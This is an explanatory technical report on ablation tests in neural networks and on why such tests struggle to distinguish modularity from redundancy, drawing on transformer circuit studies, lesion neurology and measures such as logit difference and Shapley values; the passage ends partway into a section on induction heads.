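# Whether ablation tests can tell modularity from redundancy in neural networks

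## Ablation and the inference from damage to function

An ablation test removes part of a trained neural network and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers use such tests to learn how functions are distributed across a network. If removing a part destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact, they usually take this as a sign of modularity, meaning that different functions depend on different parts. If removing a part has little effect, they often take this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that other parts can do the same work. These inferences are much older than neural networks, and either can be wrong.

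A *component* here is any part of a network that researchers can remove on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a pathway between layers, or a subspace of activations (a set of directions in the space of values the network computes internally). *Ablation* means replacing a component's output with zero, an average, or the output it produces on another input, and then measuring the change in the network's behaviour.

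### The parts of a transformer

Many of these tests concern transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation that follows as a running sum, called the *residual stream*, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer computes an output y from the current sum x and adds it, so the new sum is x + y. Layers pass information to one another only through this sum, and a layer's output stays in it unless a later layer cancels it.

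Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. A head computes a vector for each token it can attend to, weights those vectors by how strongly the current position attends to each token, and adds the weighted sum to the stream. The heads in a layer do not depend on one another and their outputs are added together, so an experimenter can delete one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. A *feed-forward layer* (also called an MLP) works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

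Before each layer reads the stream, a *normalisation* step rescales it to a standard size. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A component can therefore affect the answer directly, through what it adds to the final sum, and indirectly, by changing what later layers read. An ordinary ablation measures both effects together.

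### Three ways to remove a component

In a much-studied example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary".

Suppose that on one prompt, a head in a toy network adds 5 to the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", and the rest of the network adds 1, for a total of 6. On three other prompts, the same head adds 3, 2 and −2.

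*Zero ablation* replaces the head's output of 5 with 0. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, here (5 + 3 + 2 − 2) / 4 = 2. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the head's output on another prompt drawn at random, for instance −2. *Counterfactual ablation* replaces it with the head's output on a prompt chosen to differ from the original only in the feature under study. Here that prompt could be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, on which the head might output −4.

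| Ablation | Head's output | Logit difference, Mary minus John | Probability of "Mary" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 99.8% | right |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 73.1% | right |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 95.3% | right |
| Resample | −2 | −1 | 26.9% | wrong |
| Counterfactual | −4 | −3 | 4.7% | wrong |

(The probabilities assume that only the two names are in play.)

The forms differ in what they remove. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. In the toy case, the 5 consists of an average of 2 and a deviation of 3, and mean ablation removes only the 3. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the average. They averaged over sentences with three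 unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about who had already appeared.

Counterfactual ablation is narrower still. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" disturbs the components that identify the landmark, but not those that register an English sentence about a location, since both prompts share that feature. The test can therefore miss a component that is essential to the answer.

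In real networks, the choice of replacement value greatly affects the measured damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. On the Mary–John task in GPT-2 small, the damage from this constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. Much of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore comes from the value put in rather than the information taken out.

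### Measuring the damage

Damage is the gap in performance between the intact and the ablated network. It has four common measures. *Accuracy* is how often the network answers correctly. *Probability* is the probability the network assigns to the correct token. *Logit difference* is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen incorrect one. *KL divergence* compares the whole output distribution before ablation (P) and after it (Q), as the sum over all tokens of P log(P/Q). It registers any change in that distribution, including changes that improve performance.

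These measures can show different amounts of damage from the same ablation. In the table, mean ablation halves the logit difference but lowers the probability by less than five percentage points and leaves the answer correct. The measures also differ for intact GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues report that it ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, because words other than the two names also receive some of the probability.

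Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, since components add to logits and the measure gives partial credit. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is coarser still, because it can miss a real contribution that does not change the answer, or give all the credit to whichever one does. But if the network was favouring the wrong answer, damage that flattens all its predictions can look like an improvement in logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran the reverse experiment, restoring one head at a time while GPT-2 small processed an altered sentence. Two heads in this network push against the right name, and both stood out when the measure was logit difference, but only one did when it was probability.

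### Circuits

Few behaviours depend on a single component, so researchers look for *circuits*. They represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as a subset of these nodes and edges (a subgraph) that carries out one coherent computation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary–John task has 26 attention heads. Some detect a repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

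A proposed circuit is sufficient for a task if the network still performs the task after the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, and necessary if performance collapses when the experimenter ablates the circuit itself. Claims about modularity and redundancy rely mostly on tests of necessity.

### The origin in lesion studies

The reasoning comes from neurology. In the late eighteenth century, Franz Gall proposed that separate regions of the brain serve language and various traits of character. Pierre Flourens tested this by removing parts of animals' brains. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that his instruments were crude, that small lesions produced no specific deficits, and that he concluded that cognitive functions are spread over the whole cerebrum. This is an early example of inferring how the brain is organised from the absence of specific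 deficits.

The classic argument in the other direction dates from 1861, when the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient named Leborgne. For twenty-one years Leborgne had answered almost every question with the syllable "tan", yet he understood nearly all that people said to him and could tell the time from a watch. The autopsy showed extensive damage to the left frontal lobe, which had probably begun in its third convolution. Broca argued that a faculty that "can perish alone", while those nearest to it survive, must be independent of them. He then argued that if the lesions that abolish speech always occupy the same convolution, that convolution is the seat of speech.

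Some people with deep frontal lesions were already known to have spoken until the day they died. Broca's colleague Auburtin replied that the damage in those patients was partial and had missed the part needed for speech. Broca himself called it extremely probable that speech was located in the frontal lobes, but said there were too few cases to prove it. Later MRI scans of the brains he described showed lesions larger and closer to the midline than he had reported, according to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*.

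Modern neurologists are more cautious about inferring function from damage. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, list ten complications. For example, two regions may support the same function, different people may use different regions for the same ability, and damage to a function that many tasks share will produce many symptoms. They recommend claiming only that a lesion raises the probability of a symptom.

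In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) explicitly carried the method over to artificial networks. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then removed the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and eliminated most recognition of 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, nearly all of it on the digit 1, and removing a third lowered it by 1.4 points.

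*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* points out that a neurologist cannot rule out problems that a patient had before the lesion. An experimenter working on a neural network can choose the damage exactly and run the intact and ablated versions on identical inputs, so there is no doubt that the ablation caused the change. It is still uncertain what the change shows about the network's organisation.

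### No damage, and a lot of damage

Removing an attention head from a language model often leaves its test score unchanged. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how Michel and colleagues, in 2019, zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT individually and found that most of them mattered little. There are at least three possible explanations for any such head. The network may not use it. Another component may do the same work, or take it over once the head is gone, as do the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Or the test may have missed the head's task, because the prompts did not require it or because accuracy was too coarse a measure to detect the loss. Only the second explanation is redundancy, and a head that serves an untested task could belong to a thoroughly modular network.

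A large loss is also ambiguous because it shows that the network depends on the component, at least under that form of ablation, but not how many other functions depend on it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five language models of two to four billion parameters. For each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the Mary–John task and school science questions, they located a circuit of heads and feed-forward layers. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

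For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit hurt performance more than ablating a random set of components of the same number and type, so the circuits did matter. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm. On average, a task lost only 0.7 percentage points more when its own circuit was ablated than when another task's was, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the five models, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were feed-forward layers, which plausibly do general work that every task needs.

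With circuits made of individual neurons, the same comparison gave gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. The same models therefore look unspecialised at the level of heads and layers but fairly specialised at the level of neurons. Both results depend on comparing the *on-target effect*, the damage to the task a component supposedly serves, with the *off-target effect*, the damage to other tasks, because the on-target effect alone cannot show whether a component is specialised.

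### Comparing two networks

The inference from damage to function is harder to make when comparing networks. If networks X and Y differ in design or training, and a similar ablation hurts X more than Y, that does not necessarily mean that X is more modular or that Y has more redundancy.

The difference may come only from the networks' starting points. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the ablation lowers the logit difference by 2 in both networks. X starts at 2 and falls to 0, so its probability for the right answer drops from 88% to 50%. Y starts at 6 and falls to 4, so its probability drops from 99.8% to 98.2%. The removed components contributed the same amount to the logit difference in both networks, but Y started with a larger margin.

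Measuring in logits deals with that problem, but it is still not obvious what makes two ablations similar. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation of a circuit and argues that results are sensitive to each. Setting a head to zero may also be a much larger change in X than in Y, if the heads in X normally produce outputs far from zero.

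Even if the comparison holds up after all this and X does lose more, the result fits several kinds of organisation. X may concentrate this one task in the component, or it may route every task through it. Y may have a backup, or it may never have used the component for this task. The result directly supports only the claim that X's performance on this task, by this measure, depends more on the component than Y's does. Calling X modular would also require knowing the off-target effects in both networks, and calling Y redundant would require finding the other components in Y that can do the work.

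## Modularity and redundancy are different properties

A network is modular if its different functions use separate parts, and redundant if several of its parts can each perform the same function. A network can have both properties, either one or neither. Modularity can describe a network's wiring or its functions, and modular wiring does not guarantee modular functions.

### Structural modularity

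A network has *structural modularity* if its units form groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections between groups. The standard measure, Q, comes from the physicist Mark Newman. *Mining the Modular Structure of Protein Interaction Networks* defines it, up to a scaling factor, as the number of links inside groups minus the number expected in a random network whose nodes have the same numbers of links. For a network with L links:

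Q = (1/2L) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2L) δ_ij

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes i and j, in both orders. A_ij is 1 if a link joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise, k_i is the number of links at node i, and δ_ij is 1 if the nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

For example, a network might have two groups of three neurons, with every neuron linked to the other two in its group and a single link joining the groups. Six of the seven links lie inside groups, and random wiring would put half of all links there, so Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. With two groups of equal size, Q reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when no links run between them.

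### Functional modularity

*Functional modularity*, the sense introduced earlier, means that different functions depend on different components, which can be groups of neurons or subspaces of activations.

Béna and Goodman (2025) list the properties of functional modularity in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules. A module carries out one part of a larger function, responds only to certain inputs, has limited access to information elsewhere in the system, and can be damaged while the other modules keep working. Ablation tests address only the last of these properties.

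Modularity and redundancy need not go together. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, used two kinds of method to group the hidden units of small networks, one based on how similarly units respond to changes in the input and the other on how similarly they affect the output. Methods of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but the two kinds produced largely different ones. Because ablation measures effects on the output, a researcher who removes a group chosen by its responses may find no specific deficit.

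### Two subnetworks with few links between them

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether structural modularity produces functional modularity. They built networks from two densely connected subnetworks of 100 neurons each and varied the fraction p of possible links between the two. Each subnetwork received an image of its own handwritten digit. The whole network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even.

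This task suits a division of labour because each subnetwork needs only to recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit that encodes whether the digit is odd or even. If structural modularity were enough to produce specialisation, it should do so here.

In these networks, a fraction 1/(1 + p) of all links lies inside the subnetworks, and random wiring would put half the links there. So Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2, which simplifies to (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)].

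| Links between subnetworks, in each direction | p | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (all possible) | 1 | 0 | lowest |
| about 1,760 | 0.18 | 0.35 | little or none |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | starts to rise on two of three measures |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 | highest |

The first measure tested how well a small retrained readout could identify each digit from one subnetwork alone. The second located the 5% of weights most useful for identifying a digit and counted how many were in each subnetwork. The third compared a subnetwork's activity across images that shared one digit. The weight measure rose earlier than the others, but it rose only slightly until Q reached about 0.4.

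The 2025 study used smaller subnetworks of 25 neurons and added an ablation measure. Béna and Goodman trained one readout to name both digits from the combined activity of the two subnetworks, then masked one subnetwork and recorded the loss on each digit. The score is 1 if masking each subnetwork destroys performance on its own digit and leaves the other intact, and 0 if masking affects both digits equally. Specialisation was again weak even at Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum.

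A score of 0 can indicate either redundancy or a lack of modularity without redundancy. With redundancy, masking a subnetwork harms accuracy on neither digit, which suggests that the other subnetwork can classify both. Without it, masking a subnetwork ruins accuracy on both digits, which suggests that both depend on it. Béna and Goodman recognised a version of this problem in 2021 and checked the raw scores behind their measures.

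Specialisation depended as much on other conditions as on the wiring. It was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, because recognising one then helped identify the other. When both subnetworks saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits. With fixed images and many links, specialisation dropped as soon as the subnetworks began to communicate, so an ablation at an early step could suggest more modularity than one at a late step.

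These are toy networks, and the task requires only one bit of communication. Béna and Goodman suggest that this may be why specialisation appeared only at extreme sparsity, and a task that required more communication might move the threshold. The experiment is still a clear counterexample to inferring functional modularity from wiring, since a network with Q = 0.35, about the value for the two triangles above, can show almost none.

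### Networks trained to form clusters

Another way to test the link is to reward a network for structural modularity during training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the units of a layer into clusters and defined *clusterability* as the share of squared weights that stay within a cluster:

C = (sum of W_ij² over pairs in the same cluster) / (sum of W_ij² over all pairs)

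W_ij is the weight between units i and j. With k equal clusters, random weights give a C of about 1/k. The training objective rewarded a high C as well as good performance. In the language model Pythia-70m, two rounds of this training raised C for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97, so almost no weight remained between clusters.

Golechha and colleagues used ablations to test whether each cluster was necessary and whether it was sufficient. In an image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another was for deer. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that training for modularity makes clusters specialise. But they reported these results only for the clustered network, and an ordinary network divided into four groups might show similar patterns.

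The latest version has a new title, *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, and reaches a different conclusion. Clustered networks formed smaller circuits than unclustered ones but did not show more task specialisation. On the image task, the unclustered network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average. A smaller circuit can still overlap with the circuits for other tasks, so the two findings are compatible.

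Golechha and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small shows how easily redundancy can be mistaken for modularity. For each example that the intact model got right, they kept only one of the four clusters on at a time and counted how many failed alone. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model and about 1% in the clustered model. In the main text of the paper's first version, they interpret this as specialisation, because the clustered model seems to need fewer clusters. But in the appendix they report many examples on which only one cluster failed, so each of the other three could handle the example alone, which looks more like redundancy. It could also be neither, because the clusters divided only the feed-forward layers, and the attention heads may have been enough for some of these examples.

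In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) compared the same kind of clustering with an alternative, using photographs from 100 classes. They divided a layer of 512 units into four groups and measured the mutual information between the most active group and the image's class, which is how much knowing that group reveals about the class. With four groups, it ranges from 0 to about 1.39. It was 0.036 in an ordinary network and 0.049 in a clustered one. In a third network, only the most active group stayed on for each image, and training rewarded making that choice clear and using the groups equally overall. This *routed* network scored 0.649, and its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the ordinary network's.

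Ablation gave a different ranking. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it most often activated, then ablated each group and measured the loss of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Network | Loss on the group's own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clustered | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Routed | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

By this measure the clustered network is the most specialised, and the ordinary and routed networks are about equal. This result calls for caution because the clustered network's classes were distributed unevenly, as if it had only 2.5 groups rather than four. Any network should also show some gap, because ablating the group that a class activates most removes more of the activity for that class than for others. In the next layer, the routed network had the largest gap, at 18.2 points, compared with 13.9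 for the clustered network and 6.8 for the ordinary one. So clustering the weights does not reliably produce specialisation, and whether it appears to depends on the measure and the layer.

### Redundancy and its lookalikes

This report has so far used *redundancy* to mean that more than one component can support the same function. Biologists often use the word more narrowly. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* restricts it to structurally identical components with the same function, and uses *degeneracy* for structurally different components that can perform the same function. Two identical attention heads would be redundant in this narrow sense. A head that copies an answer from earlier in the prompt and a feed-forward layer that recalls the same answer from training would be degenerate. Both pairs are redundant in the broad sense, which is the one that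 matters for predicting whether a function survives an ablation.

The distinction matters for a component's other functions. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed measures of degeneracy and redundancy in 1999. According to *Degeneracy*, a review of the idea in biology, they regarded degenerate components as both functionally redundant and functionally independent. Such components overlap on one function and differ on others. In their simulated neural networks, degeneracy was high when the system was complex, meaning both integrated and divided into distinct parts. Networks in which all neurons fired together had high redundancy but little complexity.

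Degeneracy can make a component look more specialised than it is. Suppose component A supports tasks 1 and 2, and component C supports tasks 1 and 3. Ablating A destroys task 2 but leaves task 1 intact, because C can still perform it. An experimenter who sees damage only on task 2 might conclude that A is a module for that task and miss its role in task 1. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, note that degeneracy can also explain why several brain lesions together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

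Two other arrangements can produce the same small loss as redundancy. *Spare capacity* consists of units that do nothing for the function. In *distributed coding*, many units each contribute a little. Suppose that three networks each favour the right answer by a logit difference of 6:

- In the redundant network, two heads each produce a signal of 6, and a later layer passes on the larger one. Removing either head leaves 6.
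- In the network with spare capacity, one head produces 6 and another produces 0. Removing the second head leaves 6.
- In the distributed network, 100 units each add 0.06. Removing any one of them leaves 5.94.

One component can replace another only in the first network. In the third, a single unit alone would give the right answer a probability of about 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But any 50 of its units would leave a logit difference of 3 and a probability of 95%. No single unit is a backup for another, yet either half of the units can produce the right answer without the other half. Whether a network counts as redundant can therefore depend on how large a component the experimenter considers.

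### Units that can go and units that copy others

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) studied two kinds of apparently unnecessary unit in image classifiers. Removing *prunable* units does not change the output much. Units they call *redundant* have activity that is a linear combination of the activity of other units in the same layer. *Duplicate* is a clearer term here, because these units repeat information but do not necessarily provide a backup.

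Casper and colleagues prove that each kind can occur without the other. A small version of their proof starts with one unit whose activity is 1 and whose outgoing weight is 6, so that it contributes 6 to the logit difference. A second unit, also with an activity of 1, can join it in three ways that keep the total at 6:

| Second unit | Outgoing weights | Total without the first unit | Total without the second unit |
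|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first, with no effect on the output | 6 and 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Unrelated to the first, with no effect on the output | 6 and 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Copy of the first, with an opposing effect | 53 and −47 | −47 | 53 |

In the first case, the second unit is both prunable and a duplicate. In the second case, it is prunable but not a duplicate, because the two units' activities vary independently across inputs, although both happen to be 1 on this one. In the third case, both units are duplicates but neither is prunable, because each cancels most of the other's effect. Removing the first reverses the answer, and removing the second makes the logit difference almost nine times as large.

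None of these networks has a working backup for its first unit, even though two of them contain an exact copy of it. A copy is a backup only if the later layers can use it to produce the right answer. If the unit and its copy each had an outgoing weight of 3, removing either would leave a total of 3 and the answer would still be right. So units with similar activity are not necessarily redundant, and a large loss after ablation does not show that the information existed in only one place.

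Casper and colleagues studied how common the two kinds are in practice by training several families of image classifier at up to five widths, from a quarter to four times the usual number of units per layer. They measured prunability by ablating random sets of units and estimating how many they could remove before 20% of the network's answers changed. They measured duplication by counting the units in each layer beyond the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the layer's activity.

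In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86 and the number of duplicates by 1.79 to 2.20. In most of the other experiments, both numbers more than doubled when the width doubled. Wider networks can therefore seem more robust to ablation simply because a larger share of their units is unnecessary. Duplicates more than doubled even in networks that had memorised random labels, so their growth is not evidence that a network has learned anything general.

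Casper and colleagues also compared two families of the image classifier AlexNet that differed only in the size of their initial random weights. With small initial weights, wider networks were much more tolerant of random ablation. With larger ones, tolerance rose much less with width, but the activity of different units became more strongly correlated, and the networks developed more duplicate units. Greater width did not reduce accuracy in either family. Ablation alone would make the second family seem less redundant, although its units duplicate one another more.

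Prunability also does not separate redundancy from spare capacity or distributed coding, since a network can tolerate random ablation for any of these reasons.

### The four combinations

Suppose a network can do addition and spelling. The table shows a tiny network for each combination of the two properties, and what happens when an experimenter ablates component A.

| | Each function has one sufficient component | Each function has several sufficient components |
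|---|---|---|
| **Functions use separate components** | *Modular, not redundant.* A does addition and B does spelling. Without A, addition fails and spelling survives. | *Modular and redundant.* A and A′ can each do addition, and B and B′ can each do spelling. Without A, both tasks survive. |
| **Functions share components** | *Neither modular nor redundant.* A does both tasks. Without A, both fail. | *Redundant, not modular.* A and A′ can each do both tasks. Without A, both survive. |

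The two redundant networks give the same result, so the ablation cannot show which of them is modular, or distinguish either from a network in which A is spare. A selective loss is more informative, but it does not establish that A serves only addition. As the example of degeneracy showed, A might also support spelling in a network where another component can take over that task.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks. If ablating A destroys addition in one network but not in another, the first could be in the bottom-left cell and the second in the top-right. In that case, the network that can still add would be the modular one.

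Real networks often won't fit exactly into one cell. Two functions may share some components but not others, and a network may have a backup for addition but none for spelling. A backup may also be only partly effective, so that ablating A weakens the signal for the right sum but may not change the answer.

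## Removing one part and removing several

When ablating component A does no harm, ablating component B as well can show whether B was compensating for the loss of A. If either component is enough for the task, the network still performs it after losing one but fails after losing both. If A never contributed to the task, removing it makes no difference even when B is already gone. Joint ablations can therefore distinguish redundant components from unused ones when single ablations cannot, although the result also depends on how researchers measure the damage and divide up the network.

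### Three arrangements of two components

Let D(A) be the damage from ablating A alone, D(B) the damage from ablating B alone, and D(AB) the damage from ablating both. Damage runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss). If A and B together account for the whole task, there are three simple ways they might share it:

| Arrangement | D(A) | D(B) | D(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either component is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
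| AND: the task needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The *interaction* is the damage from ablating both components minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone:

Interaction = D(AB) − D(A) − D(B)

The interaction between two components is positive when ablating both reduces performance by more than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. This happens when each component can replace the other. The interaction is negative when the single losses overlap. If the task needs both A and B, for example, ablating A already destroys performance, so ablating B as well does no further damage. A component that does nothing for the task has an interaction of 0 with every other component, whereas a backup has a positive interaction with the component it can replace.

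A negative interaction does not always mean the task needs both components. Suppose B disrupts the task and A's only role is to suppress B. Ablating A ruins performance, but ablating B or both has no effect. The interaction is again −1. In the Sprague effect, a similar phenomenon in neurology, a second brain lesion restores an ability that the first one disrupted.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers call the OR arrangement *overdetermination*, meaning that an effect has two or more causes, each sufficient without the others. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains that this is a problem for ablation tests because they rely on a counterfactual idea of causation. In this idea, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same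 time, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still have broken if either rock had not been thrown, so the breakage depends on neither. Ablating one component tests for this kind of dependence, so it misses both components in an OR arrangement.

In Mueller's version for neural networks, two neurons both raise the activity of a third, up to a plateau. Either neuron alone brings it close to the plateau, so removing one has little effect. The two neurons may have different roles. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, while both make country names more likely. If every test question contains both kinds of term, the neurons will seem interchangeable, and only more varied questions would reveal the difference. A positive interaction is therefore evidence that the neurons are redundant on the inputs tested, but they may not be redundant on others.

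It is unclear how common strict overdetermination is. Mueller notes that the effects of components usually add up, so that each has some measurable effect, and that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Backup heads are a separate phenomenon because they take over only after another head is gone. Mueller still argues against accepting a simple method that misses a few causes. Some kinds of function may be redundant more often than others, and single ablations would then systematically miss them. Methods for finding circuits make this worse when they keep only components whose individual effect passes some threshold, because they also discard components with small effects.

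### Restoring a component instead of removing it

An experimenter can also start with both components ablated and restore one. In the OR arrangement, restoring either component recovers the whole task. In the AND arrangement, restoring one alone recovers nothing, because the other is still missing. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that removal works better for finding the parts of an AND circuit, and restoration for those of an OR circuit.

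Restoring A to a network that lacks both A and B reduces the damage from D(AB) to D(B), a gain of D(AB) − D(B). Removing A from the intact network causes damage D(A). Subtracting D(A) from the gain gives the interaction between A and B, D(AB) − D(A) − D(B). The interaction is therefore positive when restoring A reduces the damage by more than D(A).

This calculation works only if removal and restoration switch the component between the same two values. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs a case that shows how it can fail otherwise. In the simplest version, a network adds the outputs of two components and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. On input X each component contributes −0.5, for a total of −1, and on input Y each contributes 1, for a total of 2. Setting one component to zero on input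 X changes the total to −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing that component's output with its value on input Y changes the total to +0.5, so the answer becomes "yes".

The components' contributions add, although an experimenter might conclude that each component is sufficient to change the answer and that neither is necessary, as in an OR arrangement. The replacement had the larger effect because it changed the total by 1.5, while zeroing changed it by only 0.5. Khemais attributes the result to redundancy. That is a fair description of the answer, which survives the loss of either component, but not of the total, which falls by 0.5 with each loss.

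### Shapley values

Another way to deal with joint effects is to calculate each component's average contribution. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result among the players who produced it, does this by considering every order in which the components could be removed. With two components, A goes first in one order and adds damage of D(A). In the other order it goes second and adds D(AB) − D(B). The average is:

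Shapley value of A = ½ D(A) + ½ [D(AB) − D(B)] = D(A) + ½ × interaction

The Shapley value of each component is 0.5 in all three cases (0 + 0.5 for OR, 1 − 0.5 for AND, and 0.5 + 0 for additive), so it cannot identify redundancy. The formula averages the effect of removing A with the effect of restoring it, which hides the difference between those effects that distinguishes the three arrangements.

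Shapley values are still useful for measuring how much each component contributes. They always add up to the total damage, whereas single ablations give the two components a combined importance of 0 in the OR case and 2 in the AND case. They can also identify a harmful component. In the example where A suppresses B, the values are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

The gap between single and joint effects can be large. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. One analysis used data from three tissues to compare the total effect of an intervention with the sum of the effects of single components. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the two differed by more than sampling error could explain, and the median lower bound on the difference was 72.5% of the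 total effect. In such cases, a ranking of components by their single effects could be badly wrong.

### Interactions created by the measure

An interaction can also come from the scale on which researchers measure damage. Suppose A and B each add 4 to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and nothing else affects it. The intact network has a logit difference of 8 and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9997. Ablating either A or B alone lowers the difference to 4 and the probability to 0.982. Ablating both lowers the difference to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

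In logits, each single ablation does damage of 4 and the joint ablation does damage of 8, so the interaction is 0. In probability, each single ablation reduces the output by about 0.018 and the joint ablation reduces it by 0.50, so the interaction is +0.46, or 93% of the joint damage. The components look almost perfectly redundant in probability, although their contributions to the logits add. As in the earlier comparison of networks X and Y, the same loss in logits lowers probability much less near 1 than near 0.5. Measuring accuracy exaggerates the effect further, since the answer stays right until both components are removed.

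The false interaction can also go in the opposite direction. In the next table, A and B still add 4 each, but the rest of the network pushes towards the wrong answer by different amounts. The last column uses *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer and the usual training objective for language models.

| Contribution of the rest of the network | Probability, intact | Probability without A | Probability without A and B | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log loss |
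|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.500 | +0.46 | +0.66 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0 | +2.65 |
| −6 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.002 | −0.64 | +1.88 |

Measured by probability, the same two components look redundant in the top row, additive in the middle row and jointly necessary in the bottom row. Two networks with identical copies of A and B could therefore give opposite results because the rest of each network is different.

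Additive components that both favour the right answer always have a positive interaction under log loss, because the loss grows faster as the logit difference falls. The same is true under KL divergence when both ablations push the output in the same direction. In these cases, the two measures can make additive components look redundant but not jointly necessary.

Measuring in logits avoids this problem, but interactions can still arise without redundancy. For example, ablating an attention head also changes what the next feed-forward layer produces. Khemais derives an exact formula for this extra change, which an additive model (a simple sum of contributions) leaves out. The extra change vanishes if only the feed-forward layer is ablated, because the head comes earlier and does not depend on it. In 39 sets of ablations on small transformers, the additive model's predictions tended to be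 worse when these interactions were larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). The last 25 sets did not support the sharp cut-off that the first 14 had suggested between ablations the additive model described well and those it did not.

### Joint ablation of a group of heads

A larger experiment examined how language models copy repeated text. When a passage repeats, a model can predict the next token by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. The attention heads that do this are called *induction heads*. They rely on heads in earlier layers that record, at each position, the preceding token.

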